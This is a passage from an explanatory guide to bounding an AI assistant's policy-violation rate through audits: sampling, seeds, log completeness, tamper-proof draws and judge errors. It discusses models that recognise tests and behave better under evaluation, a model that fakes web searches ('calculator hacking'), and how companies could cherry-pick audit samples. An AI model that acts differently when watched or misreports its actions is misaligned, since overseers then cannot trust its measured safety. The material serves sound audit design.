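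**A beta-binomial model.** This model gives each prompt its own risk, drawn from a Beta distribution with average p and a spread set by ρ. The two parameters are a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ. The chance that all m replies to a prompt comply is the product of (b + j)/(a + b + j) for j from 0 to m − 1. At ρ = 0.5 and m = 10, the product simplifies, and the equation for the upper bound after a clean audit of 300 prompts is

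[(1 − p) × (1 − p/2) × (1 − p/3) × … × (1 − p/10)]³⁰⁰ = 0.05

The solution is 0.34%, noticeably lower than the 0.55% from the effective sample size.

The gap illustrates Kaur's objection to putting an effective size into the exact formula. The exact bound is defined for a whole number of independent trials, while an effective size is usually not a whole number and comes from an approximation to the variance. The variance alone does not determine the chance of a clean audit. A spreadsheet's Beta formula will return a result for 545.45 trials, but that result lacks the exact bound's guarantee. Kaur recommends reporting the exact bound computed from the actual counts, along with a second figure from a beta-binomial or similar model that allows for clustering.

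The beta-binomial model also has a weakness, because the auditor has to assume how risk is distributed across prompts as well as the value of ρ. If nearly all prompts carry no risk and a few leak about half the time, ρ is again about 0.5, but the bound after a clean audit is 0.50% instead of 0.34%. The effective-size figure of 0.55% is higher than both bounds, and so conservative. It seems acceptable for rough planning, as long as nobody calls it exact. Kaur's first figure can mislead readers who see it alone, since the bound from the actual counts would be 0.0998% even if all ten replies to each prompt were copies.

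Bowyer and colleagues tested several methods on simulated clusters of questions. The exact and Wilson intervals, which ignore clustering, had the wrong coverage, as did a textbook interval with a standard error corrected for clustering. Only a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model had the right coverage at every sample size they tried. This method starts with a broad assumption about both the rate and how strong the clustering is, draws many pairs of values, and weights each pair by how well it explains the data. A clean audit provides very little information about clustering, so the answer depends heavily on the starting assumption, which the auditor should report.

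### Generation seeds and copied replies

A language model writes a reply one token (roughly a word or part of one) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The generation seed fixes the random numbers used for these picks. The temperature setting controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, so in principle the seed has no effect.

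If an auditor sends the same prompt ten times with the same seed, or at temperature 0, the replies may be identical, in which case reading the other nine adds nothing to reading the first. Identical replies are becoming easier to produce. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for running language models. With this mode, users can set a seed for each request and get reproducible output even above temperature 0, with an average slowdown of about 34%. This helps in checking someone else's audit, but an auditor who wants separate trials has to give each request a different seed and record the seeds.

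Sharing one seed across different prompts is also risky. Suppose, for simplicity, that the assistant leaks data exactly when its reply starts with an unusual phrase, which it picks 0.1% of the time whatever the prompt. With separate seeds, 3,000 replies would contain no leaks about 5% of the time. If all the requests shared one seed, and so the same first random number, either every reply would start with the phrase or none would. The audit would then find no leaks for 99.9% of seeds, even though the true rate was 0.1%. Real models are more complicated, but a bound found under one seed strictly covers only that seed.

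The auditor should test with the settings that customers will get, including the temperature. Wang notes that lowering the temperature changes a model's average score, while fixing the seed leaves the average over the possible seeds unchanged. An audit at temperature 0 therefore does not bound the violation rate of an assistant that serves customers at 0.7. Both methods reduce noise, but they work only on exactly the same model.

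### Why temperature 0 is not fully repeatable

Commercial services often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. The main cause, according to a passage quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison, is varying server load. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and busier servers have larger batches. The batch size can change the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding, and a tiny difference is sometimes enough to change which token has the highest probability.

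*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the batch size and the number and type of graphics processors can all affect a model's output. The effect is especially strong in models that reason at length before answering, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

These accidental differences don't make repeats independent trials. At temperature 0, two replies to one prompt may be identical, differ by a comma or reach opposite conclusions, depending on what other users were doing. The auditor doesn't control this variation and can't assume it matches what customers will experience. It is safer to treat such repeats as copies and count the prompt once.

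### How often does the label change?

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much seeds and temperature affect refusals. The revised version of the study, which first appeared in December 2025, covers four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Larsen sent each model 876 harmful requests from the AdvBench and HarmBench benchmarks, using five seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). This produced 20 replies per request from each model, or 70,080 in all. An AI judge labelled each reply as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

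Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one kind of label across the 20 replies. The share was lower when only the seed varied:

| Model | Label changed across five seeds, temperature 0 | Label changed across five seeds, temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |

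Part of this comes from the three-way labels. Across all 20 settings, an average of 24.9% of requests changed label, but only 17.8% did when Larsen counted partial compliance as compliance, and 11.4% when partial compliance counted as refusal. The judge also sometimes labeled identical replies differently. At temperature 0, Llama gave identical text under all five seeds for 73.4% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 did so for only 17.6%, or 154 requests. The judge gave mixed labels to nine of those 154, so at least nine of Qwen 2.5's 81 label changes at temperature 0 came from the judge.

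The instability was concentrated in certain topics. Larsen sorted requests by keyword and found that for 89% of those about copyrighted material, no single label applied to 16 or more of the 20 replies. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was that unstable. A few kinds of prompt can thus account for much of the risk, and in that case repeated replies to a small number of prompts are least informative about the overall rate.

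Full compliance was least common at temperature 1.0, at 3.0% of replies, although labels varied most there. Larsen suggests that the replies may have been less coherent. By contrast, Nazeri and colleagues found harmful answers to their single prompt only at the higher of two temperature settings. An auditor therefore can't assume that a lower temperature is safer or more dangerous.

The advice to collect only one reply per prompt is meant for estimating the average violation rate. Larsen recommends at least three because the goal there was to classify each request correctly, and for Llama a single reply matched the majority label of all 20 only 92.5% of the time. An auditor who wants the average rate does not need to classify any prompt. One reply to each of many fresh prompts gives the right rate on average, even if a second reply to many of those prompts would have received the opposite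 label.

Taking the majority label could even hide violations. In Larsen's study, one request led to ten refusals, seven partially compliant responses and three fully compliant ones. The majority label is "refusal", but a user who sent that request would have got full compliance 15% of the time.

### Two units in one result: the Claude 2 model card

Sampling several responses to each prompt can make a result hard to interpret. An early example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports 4 flagged prompts out of 328. Kaur points out that Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, at temperature 1. The evaluation therefore covered 1,640 responses, but the model card counts flagged prompts, not flagged responses.

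The interval of 0.33% to 3.09% is correct for the rate per prompt. But users receive responses, and the published figures are not enough to calculate the rate per response. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, the four flagged prompts could have produced from 4 to 20 bad responses, or 0.24% to 1.22% of the 1,640 responses. A reader who divided 4 by 1,640 would get the bottom of this range and might mistake it for the estimate.

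The card does contain a hint of clustering, since about half of the sampled responses to one of the four prompts were affected. A second response to that prompt was therefore far more likely to be bad than a response to a typical prompt. Kaur's reporting template would remove the ambiguity because it includes the trial unit, the number of violations counted in that unit, the number of responses per prompt, and either ρ or the effective sample size.

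### Conversations and red-team campaigns

Replies in a conversation depend on each other even more directly, because the assistant reads the earlier messages before it writes the next one. In the medication study by Jamil and Schmitt, about 87% of conversations would have contained at least one unsafe reply if replies had been independent and unsafe at the same rates, but only 71.6% did. The unsafe replies were concentrated in fewer conversations, probably in part because the eight models differed.

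An auditor who reads whole conversations should therefore count each one as a single trial. Suppose the company's auditor picks 600 of the month's 200,000 conversations at random and reads all five replies in each, which again makes 3,000 replies. If all are clean, the 95% upper bound is 0.498% of conversations, or 996 a month. In the worst case, all five replies in each of those 996 break the policy, so the bound on violating replies is 4,980 a month. Picking 3,000 individual replies at random from the whole log takes the same amount of reading and gives a bound of 998 violating replies a month, but that sample can't give a rate per conversation.

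Outputs are even less independent in red-teaming, where a group of people or an automated system tries to make a model break its rules. In an adaptive campaign, the attacker looks at each response before choosing the next prompt. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a hundred such prompts has run one trial, because the prompts are neither independent nor alike. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or seed and carrying nothing over from the first. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse these formulas in their own favour by counting each prompt as a trial.

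Thirty separate campaigns of 100 prompts each also add up to 3,000 prompts. If none of them succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the chance that such a campaign succeeds is 9.5%, whereas treating the prompts as independent would give 0.0998%. With only one campaign, which fails, the upper bound is 95%, which is almost uninformative.

A small number of campaigns can still be strong evidence if the evaluator knows how good the attackers are. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. One failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, which divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. With a fixed set of prompts, the evaluator would need about 4,400 clean results to reduce the odds as much, if the violation rates were 0.1% for an unsafe model and 0.05% for an acceptable one. But if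 the campaign succeeds against acceptable models 85% of the time, one failed campaign divides the odds by only 1.5.

To find the success rate against unsafe models, the evaluator has to run the same kind of campaign on a model known to be capable of the harmful behaviour. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the success rate, and without it an outsider can't tell whether a campaign failed because the model is safe or because the attack was weak.

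## Does the sample represent what users receive, and who draws it?

An upper bound on the violation rate applies only to the outputs that the auditor could have sampled. Customers care about the replies they receive, so the auditor has to show that those outputs represent these replies. The auditor also has to make sure that the company can't influence which outputs are sampled.

### A clean test and a 90% leak rate

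Kaur gives a general counterexample to the idea that a clean test limits the rate in use. Applied to the company's assistant, it takes two lines:

1. The assistant leaks personal data whenever a customer pastes in a forwarded e-mail, and never otherwise.
2. One test prompt in 100,000 contains a forwarded e-mail, but nine customer messages in ten do.

A test with 3,000 such prompts has a 97% chance of finding no violations, and finding none gives a 95% upper bound of 0.0998% on the violation rate. The rate among customers is 90%. The bound is correct for the test prompts, but the calculation uses no data on what customers send. A larger test doesn't solve the problem in general, because forwarded e-mails could be even rarer among the test prompts.

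### An assumption that repairs the bound

To extend the bound to live use, the auditor needs an assumption about how far the inputs differ. Suppose no kind of input is more than w times as common in use as in the test. Write Q(x) for the share of test prompts of kind x, P(x) for the share of customer messages of that kind, and r(x) for the chance that a reply to one breaks the policy. The assumption is that P(x) ≤ w × Q(x) for every x, so

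rate in use = Σ P(x) × r(x) ≤ w × Σ Q(x) × r(x) = w × rate in the test

The upper bound therefore grows by a factor of at most w. If w is 3, a clean test of 3,000 prompts puts an upper bound of 0.299% on the rate in use, or about 2,994 violations a month. To bring the bound back to 0.1%, the auditor would need 8,986 clean replies instead of 2,995.

The rate in use reaches w times the test rate only in the worst case, where every violation comes from the kinds of input that the test under-represents most.

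If the test leaves out some kinds of input altogether, no value of w is large enough. The auditor can then treat every reply to those inputs as a possible violation and add their share of customer messages to the bound. If that share is 0.5%, the bound rises from 0.299% to about 0.8%.

The company can estimate w by counting each kind of input in both sets, but only for the kinds it has thought to count, such as particular languages, topics or message lengths. The derivation also uses the same r(x) on both sides, so it assumes the assistant treats a given message the same way in a test as in use.

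### Logs, replayed prompts and benchmarks

The sampling frame determines how much of this the auditor has to assume.

| Frame | Where the inputs come from | Where the replies come from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live log | This month's customers | The assistant as customers used it | Exists only after release, and may have gaps |
| Replayed prompts | Customers of an earlier version | The new version, run by the company | Customers and settings may have changed |
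| Public conversations | Users of other services | The new version, run by anyone with access | Often old, and unlike the company's traffic |
| Benchmark | Researchers who write or collect test prompts | The new version, run by anyone with access | Prompt frequencies do not reflect use |

The live log is the natural sampling frame for the monthly audit. It contains the replies themselves, so w is 1 if the log is complete.

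Before a release, there is no log of the new model's conversations with users, and replaying old messages is the closest substitute. Williams and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations with earlier models, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Across 60 pairs of a misbehaviour and a release, the rates in these replays and the later live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For types of disallowed content whose live rate changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while OpenAI's deliberately difficult prompts did so in seven of the 13. However, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as with the previous model.

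The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low. It was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The replays produced 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, while live use produced 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the software that ran the replays and the software that served users. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. An auditor who replays messages should therefore worry about the settings and tools around the model at least as much as about changes in what people ask. A confidence bound accounts for neither, because it covers only random sampling error.

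Outside auditors usually can't see private logs, but they can replay public conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried this with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. For recent OpenAI models, the resulting rates were within a factor of about three of the live rates on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11. The errors were about 37 times larger for misbehaviours related to tools and long tasks, which are rare in WildChat. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% were just a single greeting. An outside auditor who multiplied a bound of 0.0998% by 11 as a precaution would get about 1.1%, too high to show that the assistant met a limit of 0.1%.

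Benchmarks are further from ordinary use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations, measuring similarity once by wording and once by meaning. The average similarity between benchmark prompts was 0.18 by wording and 0.19 by meaning, but between benchmark prompts and real queries it was 0.057 and 0.055. Part of this gap may reflect the variety of real queries, which also differ a lot from one another. The figures can't be converted into a value of w.

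The real queries in that comparison were samples of ordinary use. A benchmark could differ greatly from ordinary use and still resemble what attackers send, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to test whether it does, and thinks building one matters more than enlarging the benchmarks. A benchmark is a good way for the company to find weak points in the assistant, but it can't provide the monthly violation rate.

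### Published rates from live traffic

Video platforms have measured violations in live traffic for years. YouTube publishes a "violative view rate", the share of views that go to videos that break its rules. The rate excludes spam. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube samples views, sends the videos to reviewers and combines their decisions. The trial unit is a view, so a forbidden video with a million views counts a million times as much as one with a single view.

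YouTube's violative view rate was 0.16% to 0.18%, or 16 to 18 views in every 10,000, in the fourth quarter of 2020, according to Firstpost's *YouTube discloses new 'Violative View Rate' metric* (2021). YouTube (2021) said the rate had fallen by more than 70% since the same quarter of 2017. If the range were a 95% confidence interval from a simple random sample, the sample would have contained about 650,000 views.

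A published series like this is comparable over time only while the policy stays the same. In early 2025 YouTube tightened its rules on online gambling, which slightly raised the violative view rate even though the newly forbidden videos were no worse than before.

An error rate also depends on its denominator. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongly removed posts at less than 0.1% of all content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter. Most posts are never candidates for removal, so the share of removals that are mistakes could be far higher.

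The rates per 100,000 turns from Williams and colleagues are a rare example of this kind of reporting for AI systems. They come from about 1.3 million conversations between August 2025 and March 2026 and apply best to the consumer traffic that the study included.

### A stratified sample

An auditor sometimes has good reason to draw a sample that doesn't represent what users receive. Suppose the assistant opens a customer's record before writing 5% of its replies, and the company suspects that those replies contain most of the leaks. A simple random sample of 3,000 would include only about 150 of them. The auditor can instead divide the log into strata, groups that together contain every reply exactly once, and sample each separately.

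Say the auditor reads 1,500 replies from each stratum and finds six violations, all in replies written after the assistant opened a record.

| Stratum | Replies in the month | Weight | Replies read | Violations found | Observed share | Estimated violations in the month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record opened | 950,000 | 0.95 | 1,500 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Record opened | 50,000 | 0.05 | 1,500 | 6 | 0.4% | 200 |

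Dividing six by 3,000 gives 0.2%, or 2,000 violations a month. This is ten times too high, because half the sample comes from a stratum that accounts for only 5% of replies. The correct estimate weights each stratum's share by its size:

0.95 × 0% + 0.05 × 0.4% = 0.02%

To get an upper bound, the auditor can compute a 97.5% bound for each stratum and add the bounds using the same weights. Each bound is too low at most 2.5% of the time, so the chance that either is too low is at most 5%. The exact bounds are 0.246% where the assistant opened no record and 0.869% where it did. The weighted total is 0.277%, or about 2,770 violations a month. Most of that comes from the stratum whose sample contained no violations, because 1,500 replies are a small sample to represent 950,000.

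To bound the overall rate, it is better to sample the strata in proportion to their size, with 2,850 replies from the large one and 150 from the small one. The average risk of the sampled replies then equals p, so the ordinary exact bound is valid by Hoeffding's comparison for trials with unequal risks. A clean audit again gives a bound of 0.0998%. A clean sample split equally between the strata gives a bound of 0.19%, because replies without a record are 95% of use but only 50% of that sample, which makes w 1.9.

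The proportional sample has the opposite weakness, since 150 clean replies from the small stratum bound its violation rate at only 1.98%. An auditor who needs both figures can use the proportional sample for the overall bound, then read extra replies from the small stratum and report them separately. In either design, the auditor has to define the strata before seeing any labels and calculate the weights from counts of the full log.

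### Replies missing from the log

A log can be incomplete for innocent reasons. A server may crash before saving a reply, a customer may delete a conversation, or the assistant may also answer by telephone through a system with its own records. If a share m of replies is missing and u is the upper bound for the log, the bound for all replies is

(1 − m) × u + m

The upper bound on the violation rate counts every reply missing from the log as a violation, because the sample contains no evidence about those replies. If 20,000 of 1,000,000 replies (2%) are missing, the bound is still about 2.1% even when the audit finds no violations. The missing replies account for nearly all of that 2.1%, so reading more of the log would hardly lower it.

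The company may argue that the missing replies are probably like the others. That is plausible if they were lost in a server crash, but less so if someone deleted them, since a reply containing a stranger's address may be more likely to be deleted. Without evidence that the missing replies are similar, the auditor should either use the formula or state that the bound covers only replies in the log.

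### When the model changes

A complete log from November covers only the system that ran in November. Companies often rent a language model from a provider, which can change it without telling them. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine providers and found that none published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it serves is the one in its safety reports. All nine offer dated or numbered versions, but many customers use a general name that the provider can switch to a newer model. DeepSeek, for example, has used the name "deepseek-chat" for several versions since May 2024.

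Even a fixed model can behave differently if the provider changes something around it. Abraham and Bucknall's examples are standing instructions, safety filters, search functions and the rules that route requests between models. The company can make such changes to its own assistant too, so the audit should record the whole configuration as well as the model's name.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheap way to watch for changes. The researchers repeatedly sent a model the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave to possible first tokens of the reply. A lasting shift in the average probabilities indicates a change, though possibly in the hardware or software rather than the model. They monitored 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months. At the provider Fireworks, they found nine likely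 changes in a combined 4.1 years of tracking, or 2.2 per service per year. The rate at Chutes, another provider, was 0.8.

If a service changes once a year, the chance of a change in any given month is about 8%. Checking one service every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, so the company has little reason not to do it if its provider reveals the probabilities. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach on one large marketplace revealed them. If the check detects a change, the auditor should treat replies from before and after the change as separate populations until there is evidence that the violation rate stayed the same.

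### Systems that recognise a test

The multiplier w no longer helps if the assistant behaves better when it recognises a test. The same message is then more likely to cause a violation in use than in the test, so a test that finds no violations bounds only the risk under test conditions.

Current models are good at telling test transcripts from real ones. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from a test or from real use. It scored each model by how often the model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The scores ranged from 76% to 89%, and newer models did better than older ones from the same company.

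Replaying real messages removes most of the clues that a model is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work, it labeled 5.38% of live conversations and 5.12% of replayed ones as tests. For conventional evaluations, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. The model's reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious features such as exam-style questions.

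A model that can recognise a test may not behave differently because of it, and the evidence is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several studies in which recognising a test changed how often models misbehaved. Models that mentioned being tested often behaved more safely, but the size and even the direction of the effect varied. In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave one open model the same tasks in exam-style and everyday wording. The exam-style wording led to longer reasoning and more failures to follow an instruction to give only the answer, with little consistent gain in accuracy.

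However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. The possibility of a large effect is enough to remove the guarantee, because an upper bound must hold in that case too.

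Developers can at least check how much their evaluations look like tests to the model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model says it is being tested during safety evaluations with how often it says so during live use. The rates were similar except in one evaluation of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. The developers add that a model's silence is no evidence that it is unaware of being tested.

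The monthly audit largely avoids this problem because the assistant wrote every logged reply for a real customer, before anyone chose which replies to read. For an audit before release, the company can replay whole customer messages under live settings, then check the result against the first month's log.

### Why the company must not choose the selection seed

A program draws the sample by turning a selection seed, which is separate from the generation seed, into a list of 3,000 record numbers. The same seed always gives the same list, so anyone can confirm that the auditor read the right replies. But that check can't show how many seeds somebody tried before choosing this one.

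Suppose the true violation rate is 0.2%, twice the tolerated rate. A random sample of 3,000 replies then has about a 0.25% chance of being clean, meaning it contains no violations. If the company has already searched its log for leaks, it can test 1,000 seeds in moments. The chance that at least one gives a clean sample is better than 90%. The company can then publish that seed, and every later check will succeed.

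Letting the auditor choose the seed removes this opportunity, but the company could still alter the selected replies once it learns which they are. Outsiders would also have to trust that the auditor didn't collude with the company.

### Commit, then draw

Both problems disappear if the company fixes its records before a random number that nobody controls selects the sample:

1. The company computes a hash of each reply, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. It mixes in a secret random value so that nobody can identify a reply by guessing its text. It then signs and registers the full list of hashes, which commits it to those replies.
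2. Everyone waits for a public source to publish a new random number.
3. A fixed formula combines that number with the list to select the replies.
4. The company opens the selected replies, and the auditor checks each one against its hash. A reply that the company can't or won't open counts as a violation.

Without the rule about unopened replies, the company could hide leaks by claiming it couldn't open the replies that contained them. If it fails to open two of the 3,000 and the rest are clean, counting those two as violations gives an upper bound of 0.210%, while ignoring them gives 0.0999%.

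Election auditors have long fixed a list of ballots and then used dice or another public source of randomness to pick a sample. The US standards institute NIST has described audits that use its own public random numbers. In *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026) built a version for private data called NoCherry. Its random numbers come from a network of independent organisations that jointly produce one every three seconds. Several independent servers record when the company registered its list, and the selection uses a number generated after that time.

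The draw is unbiased as long as at least one of the required servers is honest and the network has too few colluding members to control its output. Committing to 100,000 records took only 0.2 seconds on a laptop and needed about 67 bytes per record, so the company's million replies would need about 67 megabytes. The timing tests used three servers on a local set-up. Delays across the internet have not yet been measured, and this version has not yet been used in production.

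### Hidden redraws and registered names

Public randomness alone doesn't prevent redraws. The company could register several lists of the same replies in different orders. Each list leads to a different selection, and the company could show the auditor only the best one. If a single draw misses every bad record with probability e, then at least one of g independent draws does so with probability

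1 − (1 − e)^g

Karamuk and colleagues calculate the effect for 1,000 records when the audit opens 10% of them:

| Bad records | Chance of escape, one draw | Chance of escape, five hidden draws |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.0045 | 0.022 |

In the company's audit, an assistant that violates policy at the tolerated rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of producing a sample with no violations. If the company privately drew five samples and reported only one with no violations, the chance of having such a sample to report would rise to 23%. With 45 samples, it would rise to 90%.

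Hidden draws also weaken penalties. With one bad record and a 10% sample, a company that cares only about money has no reason to cheat if the penalty is at least nine times what it would gain. With five hidden draws, the penalty would have to be at least 99,999 times the gain.

NoCherry uses registered names to prevent redraws. Before the audit, the company and the auditor agree on a name, such as "replies for November 2026", and on the servers that must confirm it. An honest server accepts only one list under each name, so a second list can't obtain all the required receipts. The company might still abandon a bad draw and blame a technical fault, so the auditor asks the servers directly which list they hold under the name. The company fails the audit if it doesn't open the selected replies from that list.

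The rule works only if the auditor insists on the agreed name. A company that could invent new names or identities would get a new draw with each one, so somebody has to tie each name to a real, accountable organisation.

No draw can reveal replies that the company left out of the list. If it removes all 1,000 leaking replies before committing to the list, every possible sample of the remaining 999,000 will be clean. Detecting the omission requires other evidence, such as a separate count of messages sent or copies that customers kept. Election officials likewise use a separate procedure to check that the list of ballots is complete. The company could also commit to its replies every hour instead of every month, which would leave less time to find and remove the bad ones.

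### Fix the model before drawing the test

The order matters for tests before release too. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, showed that a model can score over 99% on an audit set its provider already knew and under 30% on fresh data from the same source. Their remedy has three steps:

1. The provider commits to the model.
2. The auditor draws fresh test data.
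3. The auditor tests the committed model on that data.

The binomial calculation requires the data to be independent of the model. The company must therefore finalize the new version of the assistant, including its instructions and filters, before the auditor selects customer messages to replay. The auditor also needs new messages for the next version, since the company has seen the old ones.

After the test, customers still need some assurance that the company's provider is running the model that passed. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose checking the provider's computation at random. The auditor sends requests that look like those of ordinary users and, only after receiving the replies, asks the provider to prove how it computed them. The provider uses cryptography to do this without revealing the model. Because rounding differs from run to run, the proof measures how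 far the model's internal scores were from those of an ideal calculation, rather than requiring an exact match. A cheaper substitute model would produce larger differences.

The formula for clean audits gives the number of checks needed. Suppose the provider cheats on 10% of requests, and each check of a dishonest reply detects the cheating 1% of the time. A random check then detects cheating with probability 0.1%, so about 3,000 checks give a 95% chance of catching the provider at least once. This number doesn't depend on how many requests the provider handles. The prototype slowed the service by only about 1%.

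The calculation assumes that the provider can't distinguish the auditor's requests from anyone else's. Guo and colleagues also consider only providers that cheat on at least a tenth of requests to save or make money. A provider that switched models for one customer in a thousand could easily escape detection. A valid proof shows only which model produced a reply, so the auditor still has to read the reply to check whether it leaks personal data.

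## What if the judge mislabels outputs?

Even with a fair sample from a complete log, an auditor relies on the judge's labels, and every bound so far assumes those labels are correct. Missed violations make the bound too low, while acceptable replies flagged as violations make it too high. People can remove the false flags with little effort by checking them, but misses are harder to correct because nobody sees them.

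### From the true rate to the flagged rate

Sensitivity, written s, is the share of violations that the judge flags. Specificity, written t, is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. Violations make up a share p of all replies, and the judge flags a share s of them. Acceptable replies make up the other 1 − p, and the judge wrongly flags a share 1 − t of those. The flagged rate, f, is therefore

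f = s × p + (1 − t) × (1 − p)

Suppose the company uses a model as its judge, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%, and the true violation rate is 0.1%. A sample of 3,000 replies then looks like this on average:

| | Replies | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Acceptable replies | 2,997 | 30 | 2,967 |

Only about 7% of the flags are real violations, and even an assistant that never broke the policy would get about 30 flags. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula for this share in medical tests, s × p/f. The share falls as violations become rarer. An auditor who counted all 32 flags as violations would report an upper bound of about 1.4%, or 14,000 violations a month, when the true number is 1,000.

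### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the auditor knows s and t, the equation can be solved for p:

f = (s + t − 1) × p + (1 − t)

p = (f + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The correction requires s + t to be above 1. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains that when the sum is exactly 1, the test is as likely to be positive for a healthy person as for a sick one, so its results carry no information and the formula divides by zero.

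Correcting for the errors of the company's judge converts a flagged rate of 1.079% to the true rate of 0.1%. But the number of flags varies by chance from sample to sample. With 32 flags in 3,000 outputs, the corrected estimate is 0.084%, and with 29 it is −0.042%. At a true rate of 0.1%, about three in ten audits would give a negative estimate.

Negative estimates also occur in practice. *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos, 2020) lists their frequency as one of the method's two main faults. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one specificity was estimated from only three labelled items, and three of the four rates corrected with it were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) replaces negative estimates with zero. Its judge had a measured specificity of 91 out of 94, so any flagged rate below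 3.2% became a corrected rate of 0%. Replacing negative estimates with zero is a reasonable convention for a chart, but the resulting zero is not evidence that the true rate is near zero.

The correction also depends on knowing the specificity precisely. If it were 98.9% instead of the assumed 99%, the sample would contain three more false flags, and the corrected estimate would rise by about 0.13 percentage points, which is more than the tolerated rate of 0.1%.

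### Checking the flags by hand

Having a person read every flagged reply is simpler, and here that means reading about 32 replies instead of 3,000. If the reviewer is right about each one, no false flags remain and the calculation no longer includes the specificity. The review won't find violations that the judge missed, though, because the reviewer reads only the flagged replies.

After the review, a randomly chosen reply counts as a confirmed violation only if it breaks the policy and the judge flagged it. The chance of that is s × p. The exact method therefore gives an upper bound, u, on s × p, and dividing by s gives the bound on the violation rate:

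bound on p = u/s

If the reviewer confirms no violations in the 3,000 replies, u is 0.0998%. With a sensitivity of 80%, the bound on p is 0.0998%/0.8, or about 0.125%, which is 1,248 violations a month instead of 998. To bring the bound back to 0.1%, the auditor needs 3,744 replies with no confirmed violations instead of 2,995. This adds little work for people, since the judge checks the extra replies and people review only the ones it flags.

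### When the sensitivity is an estimate

The company has to measure its judge's sensitivity, typically by giving it replies that people have already labelled as violations. If it catches 40 out of 50, the observed sensitivity is 80%, but a judge with a lower true sensitivity could have caught 40 by luck. Izbicki and colleagues say the correction's other main fault is that users often ignore this uncertainty and treat a test's accuracy as known. Most of the intervals in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* also treat it as known. Rogan and Gladen's own interval allows for the uncertainty, but it relies on a bell-curve approximation and performs poorly.

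A safe method is to split α between the two uncertainties:

1. Use 2.5% for the sensitivity. The exact lower bound for 40 out of 50 at 97.5% confidence is 66.3%.
2. Use 2.5% for the audit. The exact upper bound on s × p for a clean sample of 3,000 at 97.5% confidence is 0.123%.
3. Divide: 0.123%/0.663 is about 0.185%, or roughly 1,850 violations a month.

As with the bounds for two strata, the chance that either bound is wrong is at most 5%.

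| Labelled violations caught | Lower bound on sensitivity | Upper bound on violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 44.4% | 0.277% |
| 40 of 50 | 66.3% | 0.185% |
| 400 of 500 | 76.2% | 0.161% |

The split can be unequal. With 1% for the sensitivity and 4% for the audit, the bound for 40 out of 50 falls to about 0.168%. The auditor has to choose the split in advance.

### Planted violations are often easier to catch

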